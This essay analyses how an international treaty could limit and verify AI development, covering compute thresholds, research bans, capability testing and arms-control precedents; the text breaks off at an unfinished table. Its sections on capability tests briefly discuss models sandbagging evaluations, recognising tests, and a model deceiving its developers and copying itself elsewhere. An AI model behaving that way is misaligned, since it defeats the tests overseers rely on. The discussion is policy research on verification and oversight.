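Each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers whose work comes close to being restricted and punishes violations. It would also take reports from people who accidentally discover something restricted. Governments would check on one another through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. *The Closing Window* adds that a government would find it hard to recruit the best of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

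Researchers could still move to a country that refuses to cooperate. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them out of its classified military research too. Even a state with no secret programme would need some way to convince its rivals that it has none.

The draft adds a check on training runs. Any run above 10²² operations may use only techniques from an approved list. Developers have to show inspectors their code and data beforehand, and an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had been doing banned research. This is clever because researchers who break the ban can't use their discoveries in a large run without revealing them. But the check doesn't cover runs below 10²² operations, which are unmonitored.

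Better data is also harder to recognise than a new algorithm. The draft's definition of a method includes choosing and generating data, but a company could use an approved filtering technique and still assemble a much better dataset. If most progress comes from data, as Patel and Han's experiments suggest, inspectors would have to judge what a model would learn from a dataset. Experts would also have to maintain the whitelist, deciding whether a small change to an approved method makes it a new one.

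### When AI does the research

All of these checks except the whitelist depend on watching people. If AI systems can do the research, an interviewer has nobody to question and a secret programme needs few recruits. Scher and Thiergart expect AI to automate this research relatively early, because it is largely ordinary research and engineering.

The draft makes the problem worse by letting people keep running existing models. According to *The Closing Window*, a cluster of only a few chips can run a copy of a frontier model. If such a model could do AI research, verifiers would have to monitor very small clusters. Ordering the developer to delete the model wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how to prove that no copies remain.

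According to IFP's summary, AI company employees claimed in the July 2026 letter that their companies are close to fully automating AI research. If they are right, a ban on research by humans would need to be combined with controls on inference from the first day. The ban alone could still slow a country's progress by preventing open collaboration, but it would no longer reliably keep a compute threshold effective.

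### Plan A and its critics

Plan A, a widely discussed plan from the AI Futures Project, takes almost the opposite approach to a compute cap by holding back algorithmic progress while letting compute grow. It appears in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Forethought, the largest training runs in the scenario reach 10³² operations in 2035. In the plan's supplement, the world's stock of AI compute grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, and then by between 26% and 100% a year until 2040.

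Progress through hardware has some advantages over progress through algorithms. Forethought, which criticises the plan, accepts that better algorithms are likely to leak to secret projects, while data centres can't. A large model that reasons in readable text is also probably easier to supervise than a small, efficient one that reasons in a form people can't read.

The plan relies on "total research transparency" to control algorithms. Anyone could see nearly everything that an AI company's researchers can see, and could run the same experiments (Cotra, 2026, *Total research transparency would be nice*). Model weights and customers' data would stay protected. Governments would watch the research and agree to ban whatever they found too dangerous.

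Total transparency would greatly reduce the verifier's shortage of expertise. Researchers at rival companies know best what a new method can do, and they would have a strong incentive to report a competitor that broke the rules. Cotra, who works at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI companies' models, says that checking on companies is much harder today. For a recent report on the risks of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance, and the companies could redact the answers. But total transparency would expose extremely valuable trade secrets and give up much of the American lead over China. Cotra expects governments will probably have to settle for outside auditors.

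Transparency alone wouldn't slow the research. Romeo Dean, one of the plan's authors, acknowledged on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation, according to a comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement. Another commenter doubts that regulators could slow it much. The commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a new training dataset, after which academics begin to suspect that its model has become smarter, though the usual benchmarks don't show it. By the time an overworked American agency has raised the matter with its Indian counterpart, three other companies have copied the method. The commenter thinks such a system could slow algorithmic progress by a factor of two at most, and is more confident that governments could control chips, factories and chipmaking machines.

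Forethought gives a technical reason for the same doubt. If many improvements work best in large models, larger training runs make them easier to notice. If nobody had invented the Transformer before 2026, even a badly built one would now beat the older designs so clearly that researchers could hardly miss the difference. Under Plan A, training compute would increase a millionfold while researchers were asked not to use much of what they found.

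### The "dry tinder" objection

Forethought worries more about the deal collapsing. It compares the growing stock of chips to dry tinder piling up while a fire is held back. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. By 2033, the plan would have multiplied the world's compute by about 100, so an explosion that would have taken a year at the start of the deal would take about two weeks. By 2040, after another hundredfold increase, it would take about 14 hours.

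Plan A tries to ensure that neither country would gain by cheating. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, where China could destroy them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. Forethought doubts that either government would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China would have to start a process in which both countries would lose their data centres, and probably their chip factories and robots too. A later president might not follow through, and even a few days' hesitation could be too long.

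Forethought would therefore begin by banning new chip factories and letting capabilities grow slowly through better software. Its main argument is that this choice is easier to reverse. Governments that change their minds can build more data centres later, but they will be reluctant to demolish existing ones. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall.

Oliver Habryka, whose organisation Lightcone helped produce the scenario, prefers a similar variant. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, he proposed heavily restricting the supply of compute. Algorithms would keep improving, but more slowly because researchers would have fewer chips. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

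That estimate depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Suppose a dangerous capability needs a thousand times more compute than anyone can assemble. If the requirement falls by a factor of 1.57 each year, the restriction lasts about 15 years, the low end of Habryka's range. It lasts about six years if the yearly factor is 3, and three years if it is 10.

A follow-up post from the plan's own team, also called *Plan A*, suggests writing a version of the scenario that limits compute instead of algorithms, and says a compute limit would be easier to enforce. The weakness of this approach is secret projects. In the discussion with the AI Futures Project, a defender of Plan A argued that 100,000 hidden chips would matter little in a world full of data centres but might give their owner a decisive advantage in a world that had dismantled its data centres. A critic replied that the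 chips would probably wear out in about five years, and that countries willing to destroy their own chipmaking machines would be quick to bomb anyone they caught cheating.

Habryka's variant looks like the better starting point for a treaty between rivals. It relies mostly on counting chips, which inspectors can already do at declared sites, while Plan A requires governments to agree quickly and repeatedly on which algorithms are dangerous. But algorithmic progress can weaken the threshold in Habryka's variant, so somebody has to keep measuring that progress.

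### Who knows where the number should be

Inspectors can enforce a compute threshold without understanding the latest algorithms. A treaty needs that expertise only occasionally, in the one office that resets the threshold, which must know how much algorithms have improved to do so sensibly. This is an advantage over a rule that requires the expertise at every inspection, but the office would still have to judge the improvement correctly, and both sides would have to trust it.

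Public data would be of little help in keeping the limit effective. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates algorithmic progress from trend lines through as few as three models, and has too little data to show whether progress differs between small and large models. A treaty would make the data even scarcer, because developers would train fewer large models and publish less about their methods.

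Scher and colleagues expect the monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations to keep the technical body somewhat informed. But because these runs are limited to approved techniques, they would show whether better data was making models more capable but reveal little about a method invented in secret.

The office could instead run its own experiments and train the best model it can at the current limit every year, for around a million dollars a run. But to learn what a determined cheater could achieve, its staff would have to look for better algorithms, which is the research that the treaty bans. Any better algorithm they found would be a secret worth stealing, and both the American and Chinese experts in the office would know it. Making every algorithmic improvement public would remove the need for such an office, but anyone with a few unmonitored chips could then use those improvements.

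## Adding capability tests to a compute limit

Whoever resets a compute threshold has to judge what models trained at that threshold can do. An agreement could require tests of those models and make its rules depend on the results. It could also drop the compute limit and restrict only capabilities.

### The case for limiting capabilities directly

Governments worry about what AI systems can do, and a capability limit restricts that directly. In *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, Heim and Koessler (2024) write that compute correlates imperfectly with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. A compute limit relies on all three correlations, but a capability limit relies only on the last.

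A capability limit also stays effective as algorithms improve. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen violates the limit whether its developer used 10²⁶ operations or 10²³. Developers can't evade the limit through distillation or better data, and testers can give a model as much inference compute as an attacker could afford. Large models remain legal if they are harmless.

Governments that disagree about the danger may also find such a rule easier to accept than a compute cap, which requires them all to give something up from the first day. The rule is often an if-then commitment. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post about Anthropic's safety policy, quote a version in which a model with capability X requires safety measures Y, and the developer delays if those measures aren't ready. A government that expects dangerous AI in thirty years gives up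 little by agreeing to this, while one that expects it next year gets the protection it wants.

A capability limit can still become outdated, because the same ability becomes less dangerous as defences improve. Heim and Koessler therefore doubt that regulators should hold capabilities to a constant level. But a capability limit that is outdated in this way is too strict, whereas algorithmic progress makes a compute cap too loose.

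### Anthropic's thresholds in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is a working example with four thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It reaches the second if it could replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would need to design new ones. The third covers AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely.

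The fourth threshold concerns automated research. Anthropic considers it met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' normal progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings 3× more compute and 3× better algorithms, or 9× in total, so a year at double pace brings 9², or 81×.

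Anthropic used to promise safety measures that would keep its models' risk acceptable whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a model that crosses the fourth threshold if it clearly leads its competitors and can't make a strong safety case. Holden Karnofsky, who led the change, accepts that the earlier policy gave the impression that Anthropic had committed to pausing unilaterally.

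In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) thinks it is better for a company to be honest about these constraints than to leave commitments in place that it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. An international agreement could remove the competitive pressure Anthropic describes, but only if each side believed the other's test results.

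Some of Anthropic's recent steps follow the if-then pattern. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company has stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can catch up. According to Parekh, the pause lasts until the company's classifiers for detecting misuse improve. The legislation that Amodei outlined the same day would apply the same principle to training, by blocking models whose safety and security hadn't kept up with their capabilities.

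### What a test asks of the verifier

**Access.** A capability tester needs to use the model, preferably before release and without its safety training, whereas an inspector who counts chips needs to enter a building. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that developers need to protect their models and evaluators need to protect their tests, and that current methods are especially weak at protecting the tests. This could be a serious obstacle between rival states. A test for help with biological weapons might reveal which steps a government's experts consider hardest, and a developer who kept the questions could train its next model to fail them.

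Companies have begun to give outside evaluators better access. Amodei reports that evaluators with employee-like access have started work at Anthropic. The company's policy also requires an outside review when a risk report covers a model above the fourth threshold and the public version leaves out important information. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. But Anthropic calls the practice an experiment, because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for it. Anthropic also chooses the reviewers, which a rival government wouldn't accept.

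Testers have to draw out a model's full abilities, which researchers call elicitation. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of the time would overlook important threats or fail to bring out everything a model could do. Small changes in the wording of a question can greatly change a model's answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after training can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A tester who left out these improvements might therefore mistake a model for one trained with a twentieth of the compute.

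Testers can compensate by using advantages that an attacker lacks, such as permission to fine-tune the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that this works only while the weights are secure, since a thief could fine-tune them too. It also takes frontier expertise, and the people who know best how to improve a model after pretraining work for the companies being tested.

**Tests that still discriminate.** Benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out, shows why:

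expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. With α = 1, models that are 3 and 5 units above the benchmark's difficulty score 95% and 99%, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide. On a benchmark 4 units harder, the same models score 27% and 73%. Researchers can put old and new models on one scale by fitting the equation to many benchmarks at once, as long as some models have taken both the easier and the harder tests.

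The result is still awkward to write into a treaty. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, because modelling assumptions determine the distance between scores. A rise from 165 to 175 may not mean the same as one from 195 to 205. Epoch AI also changed its statistical method in November 2026, according to *Our latest work*, so a treaty would have to name the version it used. A general score also doesn't show whether a model can design a virus. That requires tests of the specific danger, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, judged in 2025 that the existing ones were inadequate.

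Even a company with complete access can find its own threshold hard to apply. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes two Anthropic documents from November. In the first, about the newly released Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said the model had not met the automated research threshold but called this assessment uncertain. A day later, it told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. Zinner considers the two statements consistent because the first covers a single model and the second covers the direction of the company's research. The parties to a treaty, however, would have to agree in advance which kind of evidence counts. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed.

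A capability limit would give companies a reason to make their models deliberately underperform on tests, known as sandbagging, whereas they now compete for high scores. A company selling a model would struggle to hide the model's ability for long, because customers would notice. Sandbagging is therefore a bigger problem for models that companies use only internally, which are also the most likely to speed up AI research.

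The model itself might also underperform on the tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges that those capabilities could be stronger, and that models could recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. A foreign inspector would have even less reason for confidence, because they would know less about how the model was trained.

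Because of these problems, tests are better at showing that a model has a dangerous capability than that it lacks one. Completing a dangerous task under realistic conditions is good evidence that a model has the capability, but when a model fails, the tester may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have held back. One of the main attractions of a capability limit is that it spares harmless large models, but this depends on showing that they lack dangerous capabilities.

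### Testing after the model exists

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute settled for a compute limit because nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, when the model may already be impossible to contain. A developer could also cross a capability limit by accident, which is less likely with a compute limit because developers plan their compute in advance.

How serious this is depends on the danger. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon does no harm while it is stored securely and nobody uses it, so a test before release may be early enough. That test comes too late if someone steals the weights first, or if the model can deceive its developers and copy itself elsewhere. Companies also use new models in their own research, often before release. Amodei's proposed legislation partly addresses this. According to Parekh's summary, companies would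 have to assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and outside testers could block both internal training and release.

Testers could also examine the model during training. For example, 2,000 H100s, each running at 40% of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, would take 130 days to perform 9 × 10²⁴ operations. Testers who paused the run at 10²⁴ operations and at each doubling after that would examine the model after about 14, 29, 58 and 116 days of training. But a partly trained model hasn't had its post-training, so testers would have to do some of that themselves each time or risk underestimating what the model can do. An ability might also appear between two tests.

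A forecast could come earlier still, and Anthropic's November decision relied on one. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered capability forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagreed so much. Companies now have more data, but rivals would have little reason to trust a forecast from a company whose training run depended on it.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models to test, and the test results to decide which restrictions apply. A developer that expects to exceed the compute threshold notifies the regulator before training and takes precautions, such as protecting the weights against theft. Evaluators then test the model after post-training and assess its risk. The regulator requires further measures if the model is dangerous; otherwise, the developer can drop precautions that proved unnecessary.

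They argue that a crude measure should trigger only light obligations, and that heavier ones need better evidence. Other laws work this way. American environmental regulators first check whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and study the ecological risk in detail only if it does. The EU requires online platforms to assess their risks to society once they have 45 million monthly users there, though that number doesn't show whether a platform is harmful.

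The compute filter also reduces the number of models that need testing. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argued in 2024 that a rule based on capabilities alone would require expensive tests of every new model, which would ruin many startups and waste time on thousands of obviously harmless models. Testers need some way to choose which models to test, and the article found the alternatives to compute, such as the number of users, less closely related to capability and often impossible to measure before release.

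Heim and Koessler, writing about regulation within a country, think compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures a developer must take. MIRI's cap forbids any training above a compute threshold. Both designs rely on models below the threshold being safe. The filter also relies on the tests working, but it lets harmless models above the threshold go ahead.

Drafters can set a filter much lower than a ban, because a harmless model caught by the filter only has to be tested. Heim and Koessler suggest a safety buffer of about a factor of ten to allow for future post-training improvements. They would count only pretraining compute, which made more sense when the EU drafted its AI Act. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that pretraining was then 90% to 99% of the total. A filter designed now should count all training compute.

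### Letting test scores adjust the limit

The AI Futures Project would use tests to correct the compute limit. The government, or outside testers with access to companies' internal models, would regularly measure capabilities, perhaps with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The tests would include private benchmarks, which are harder to train for. If capabilities rose faster than planned, the government would raise the minimum shares of compute that Lifland and colleagues reserve for customers and safety research, leaving less for improving models.

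This feedback addresses the problem of choosing a threshold without knowing how fast algorithms will improve. Testers don't have to understand a secret new training method, because its effect shows up in the scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also describes how to detect sudden accelerations from such scores, including ones that automated research might cause.

A treaty could adjust a cap on training runs in a similar way:

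new cap = C × 10^((T − S) ÷ k)

Here C is the training compute of the model tested, S is its score, T is the highest score the parties will allow, and k is the number of points gained from ten times more compute. Suppose a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations scores 207, and the parties set T at 195. If k is 10, the new cap is 5.7 × 10²³ operations. If k is 15, it is 1.4 × 10²⁴, about two and a half times as high. These values of k are illustrative. Someone would have to estimate the real value and keep the estimate current, which is harder than running the test.

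The main gap in public capability scores is their coverage of smaller models. Epoch AI says in the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* that it prioritizes testing frontier models, so its data on smaller ones is less complete. But an unexpectedly strong small model is the best evidence that a compute limit has become too loose. A treaty body would need to test some models below the threshold, perhaps chosen at random, instead of relying on public scores.

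### Capability findings that trigger stricter limits

A capability finding can also trigger a stricter input limit that the parties agreed on beforehand. IFP proposes this for automated AI research. *Coordinated Pausing* describes an earlier version for companies. When a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research. Other developers are told and pause related work too, and they all resume only after putting adequate precautions in place. The paper considers four ways to organise this: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor, and a legal requirement.

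ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, suggests a specific trigger. Companies would devote a quarter of their compute to safety by the time a model scored 205 on the Epoch index, and more as capabilities grew. The strongest public model at the time of the 2026 Binance hack scored 169. ptd puts the damage from that attack at $3 billion to $6 billion, compared with $700 billion for the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, and assumes that danger doubles with every five points. A model scoring 205 would then be about 150 times as dangerous as one scoring 169, roughly the ratio between the two disasters. ptd admits that the assumption is heavily simplified, and the number is best read as an example of how specific a trigger can be.

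The response to a capability test matters as much as what triggers it. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research into improving later ones. The mathematician Olle Häggström calls this wait hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once AI starts improving itself. Six 14-day waits add up to 12 weeks. Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes for legislation would add up to 12 to 18 months, if they didn't overlap with other work.

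A treaty between rivals could impose the stricter limit automatically when either side's testers reported a positive result, so that neither government could veto it, and require both sides to agree before lifting it. A government might abuse this rule to slow a rival down, but the limit would also bind its own companies.

### One model under all three designs

Suppose an agreement has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations and treats a score of 205 as dangerous. A developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations in the 130-day run described earlier. The developer reports the run honestly, and the finished model would score 207 on a thorough test.

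Under the basic filter, nobody has to test this model. An inspector can confirm its operation count and still miss the danger. The drafters could solve the problem by using Heim and Koessler's tenfold buffer to lower the filter to 10²⁴ operations. A less demanding, partial remedy is to apply the threshold to the top of the 30% error range that the European Commission allows. The top of that range is 1.17 × 10²⁵ for this model, so it would need a test. Transformer mentions another option from versions of California's SB 1047, which also covered models with capabilities similar to those of models above the threshold. But somebody would have to suspect that this model was one of them.

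If the treaty uses test scores to adjust the limit, the verifier finds the dangerous model at the next round of measurements, and only if that round includes models below the threshold. With quarterly rounds, that could be three months after training ends. The verifier would then lower the limit for later runs, but the model would still exist, so the treaty would need a separate rule to keep it from being released, copied or used for research.

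A trigger at 205 also comes after training, though the stricter limits take effect as soon as the testers report. A lower trigger, at 195, might prevent the run. If an earlier model had scored 197 and the cap had then fallen to 10²⁴, the developer's declared run would be illegal before it began. If the developer went ahead secretly, the run would pass the new cap after about 14 days, and catching it would require the nearly complete accounting of chip time needed to enforce a cap of 10²⁴. The lower trigger also fails if scores jump from below 195 to 207 in one generation.

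| Design | Does it catch the model? | When | Expertise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter at 10²⁵ | No | Never under the basic rule | Compute accounting, and skilled testers for models above the filter |
| Filter at 10²⁴ | Yes, if the test works | During or just after training | The same, but with more models to test |
| Scores adjust the cap | Yes, if tests cover models below the cap, but it restrains only later ones | Up to three months after training, with quarterly tests | Skilled testers, and analysts who can convert scores into compute |
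| Trigger at 205 | Yes, if testers examine it | After training | Skilled testers, then compute accounting |
| Trigger at 195 | Yes, if an earlier model set it off | Before training if declared; possibly after about 14 days if secret | Skilled testers for the earlier model, then very complete compute accounting |

The filter at 10²⁴ and the trigger at 195 look like the best pair. The filter would identify models worth testing, and the parties could use their scores to tighten the cap before any model reached 205. The cap should remain even when tests find nothing, because that is weak evidence of safety and nobody can test a model that its developer has hidden. The parties could lower the cap quickly after positive results, but they should require much stronger evidence to raise it.

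Rivals could start building the necessary skills before they agree on any limit. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify compliance. It also wants national AI institutes to build technical capacity together. American and Chinese testers could begin with models whose weights are already public and compare how much ability each team draws out of them. Neither side would have to reveal a model of its own.

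## Comparing the draft with earlier limits on countable things

MIRI's draft treaty sets its limits in arithmetic operations because nobody can measure danger directly. Governments have made similar substitutions before, limiting the tonnage of warships, the number of missile launchers, the size of underground nuclear tests and the speed of exported computers. These limits often held, but states and companies put their effort into whatever the rules didn't cover.

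### Warships by the ton

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy tried to end a race to build battleships. A navy's fighting power depends on armour, speed, gunnery and training, which the five governments could hardly have combined into a measure they all accepted, so they limited tonnage and gun calibre instead. No battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The treaty also defined the ton and measured ships by "standard displacement", which included crew and ammunition but not fuel, so the extra fuel needed by navies with distant bases did not count towards their limits.

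The Washington Naval Treaty stopped the battleship race for more than a decade, and the parties scrapped dozens of ships. But it limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns without capping the total. All five navies were soon building cruisers right up to that limit. Italy's Zara class exceeded it by more than 1,000 tons, and the treaty provided no inspectors to check.

The London treaty of 1930 capped British, American and Japanese cruiser tonnage, with separate allowances for ships with guns over 6.1 inches and ships with guns of 6.1 inches or less. Japan had used up its allowance for the larger guns, so it built four Mogami-class cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. After leaving the treaty system at the end of 1936, it replaced each ship's guns with ten 8-inch guns. The remaining powers had an escape clause for this situation, which they used in 1938 to raise the battleship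 limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was already building the Yamato, which displaced more than 60,000.

Like the 1922 cruiser rule, a cap on individual training runs limits the size of each one but not the number. Developers would train up to the limit as often as they liked and use their remaining chips for inference. A software overhang of the kind Lifland describes would also give a developer a head start once its government left the agreement, much as the Mogami class did for Japan.

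### Missile launchers and warheads

By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other would acquire enough accurate nuclear warheads to destroy its missiles in a first strike. Satellites could photograph silos and missile submarines but not the warheads inside a missile's nose, so the SALT I Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for five years. The United States had 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had about 1,600. Separate ceilings covered submarines. Each country checked the other's compliance from outside its territory and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

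The agreement didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile. The United States had begun deploying missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970. By the late 1970s it had 550 Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each and 496 Poseidon missiles with about ten each, or around 6,600 warheads on 1,046 launchers. The Soviet Union began deploying such missiles in the mid-1970s. The agreement also restricted "heavy" missiles, but the two sides had never settled what made a missile heavy, and the Soviet Union exploited this by replacing a "light" missile with the much larger SS-19.

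The SALT II treaty of 1979 dealt with the warheads through a counting rule. If either side had ever flight-tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them. The US Senate never ratified SALT II, but the START treaty of 1991 limited warheads as well as launchers and let inspectors examine the missiles.

Capability per operation is closely parallel to warheads per launcher, so a compute treaty could borrow the SALT II rule. Once anybody had shown that a technique halves the compute needed for training, inspectors would count every later run as if it had used that technique, without having to find out what the developer had done. The rule would be harsh on less skilled developers, though, and it works only if inspectors can detect the improvement. The superpowers could watch each other's missile tests from a distance, but a laboratory can test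 a new algorithm without anyone outside noticing.

### Nuclear tests and the seismograph

The limits on nuclear testing depended more directly on measuring instruments. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to verify a complete ban. They proposed a network of 160 to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten ships. They expected it to identify most underground explosions down to about five kilotons, the energy of 5,000 tons of TNT. Inspectors would visit the sites of doubtful events.

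American tests in Nevada that autumn produced weaker signals than the experts had assumed. The US government concluded that the network would be unreliable for explosions below about 20 kilotons, and in 1960 it proposed banning underground tests only above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, roughly equivalent to that yield. Scientists had also worked out that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would shake the ground much less. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) uses this theory to illustrate how technical doubt is used in politics. Opponents of a ban assumed that hiding a test this way would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught.

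By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty signed later that year banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspectors, and both countries then carried out hundreds of them.

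In 1974 they agreed to a limit of 150 kilotons on those tests, about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. Explosions that large are easy to detect, so the problem became estimating their size:

magnitude = a + b × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

The constant a depends on the rock around the test site. With b at about 0.75, an error of 0.3 in a changes the estimated yield by a factor of 2.5, so a legal 100-kiloton test can look like an illegal 250-kiloton one. The Soviet site transmitted shock waves better than Nevada did. In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists attributed the high yield estimates to the difference in geology. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's test site. A protocol providing for on-site measurements followed, and the treaty, signed in 1974, came into force in 1990.

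Rivals who estimate each other's training compute from chip counts would face the same problem, because the share of peak speed that chips achieve varies, just as the rock does. They could measure a few training runs together before the limit takes effect, while any disagreement is still a technical matter. Daley recommends joint testing of this kind and cites the international Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that the later comprehensive test ban adopted. He thinks AI would need much shorter cycles.

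Daley also warns that better monitoring could make agreement harder. Records that prove compliance may also reveal how a laboratory schedules its experiments, or how quickly a state could mobilise its chips. A government that fears this will release less data, which will increase its rival's doubts. Opponents at home will then use those doubts to demand more intrusive checks. The seismographs of 1963 posed less of this problem because they revealed little except explosions and earthquakes.

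### Supercomputers by operations per second

US export controls on supercomputers are the nearest precedent for a compute threshold. The government worried that its adversaries would use fast computers to design nuclear weapons, break codes and hunt submarines. It could rarely observe those activities, so it restricted the machines.

Until the mid-1980s, exporters needed permission to sell almost any computer to a communist country. Personal computers made that rule unworkable, and the US government lifted it for the first of them in January 1985. By then it had agreed with Japan, the other main producer, to control about ten of the world's fastest machines by name. In 1991 the two countries replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), roughly one five-millionth of the speed of an H100. Any computer above the threshold counted as a supercomputer,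 and its sale required security safeguards.

Officials calculated MTOPS from a machine's hardware alone, adjusting for the types of operation it performed and the length of the numbers it handled. They wanted a simple formula that didn't depend on software, and they only needed it to identify sales that deserved a closer look.

Ordinary workstations soon approached the limit. In 1993 an employee of the computer maker Silicon Graphics asked President Clinton to raise it because her company was already building workstations that exceeded it. The limit rose to 1,500 MTOPS in early 1994, and within a year the administration began another review.

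### The analysts' test of viability

For that review, the government commissioned *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). Policymakers could use it to test whether any threshold made sense. The controls rested on three premises: some important military problems needed high-performance computers, hostile countries had the skill to use them, and governments could control the machines. The first and third premises lead to a comparison between two machines.

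Let R be the least powerful computer that can do a feared job, such as designing a particular weapon. Let U be the most powerful computer whose spread governments can't control. A threshold T can keep the job out of reach only if

U ≤ T < R

If U exceeds R, the adversary can buy an adequate machine regardless of the law, and no threshold helps. When there are many feared jobs, a threshold can't prevent those with R below U, so T should lie between U and the lowest R among the rest. The gap between U and R tends to shrink because U rises as ordinary computers improve, and R falls as better algorithms and software reduce the computing a job needs.

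To estimate U, Goodman and colleagues looked at each machine's size, price, sales and distribution, and at how easily a buyer could add processors later. They assumed that a new model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch. For R, they asked the people who did the work how small a computer they could manage with. The answers were often surprisingly low. For example, engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a 958-MTOPS machine.

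In mid-1995 the study put U at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of important military uses began at about 7,000 and another at about 10,000, so a threshold above U could still cover them. But computers powerful enough for designing a first nuclear weapon, or for much code-breaking, were already beyond control. Goodman and colleagues expected U to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They recommended a review at least once a year.

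In January 1996 the government set a limit of 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and 2,000 for military ones. The higher limit was reasonable because the study found that moving from 4,000 to 7,000 would give up control over very few additional military uses. But the next increase didn't come until 1999. If the study's forecast was right, the limit stayed below the controllable level for about two years.

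In 1998, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer published a follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, which judged the controls viable but much weaker. It had become hard to find a very important use that a hostile country would probably pursue and that was possible only on computers that could be controlled.

### A thousandfold increase

Buyers also got around the limit. McLoughlin and Fergusson report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that Russia evaded the licensing rules to install 16 IBM computers at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Getting them moved took two years of negotiation. A Chinese military research institute obtained an American machine through a distributor in Hong Kong and later had to return it.

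Congress responded by making each increase harder to justify. Under a law for the 1998 budget year, the president had to report whether foreign companies sold comparable machines, all the military uses of the computers that would no longer be controlled, and what those uses meant for national security. Any increase in the limit above which sellers had to notify the government could take effect only after six months, later cut to 60 days. The limit still rose rapidly. The table shows the definition of a supercomputer up to 1994, and after that the level above which civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia needed a licence.

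| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | State of ordinary computers, or reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
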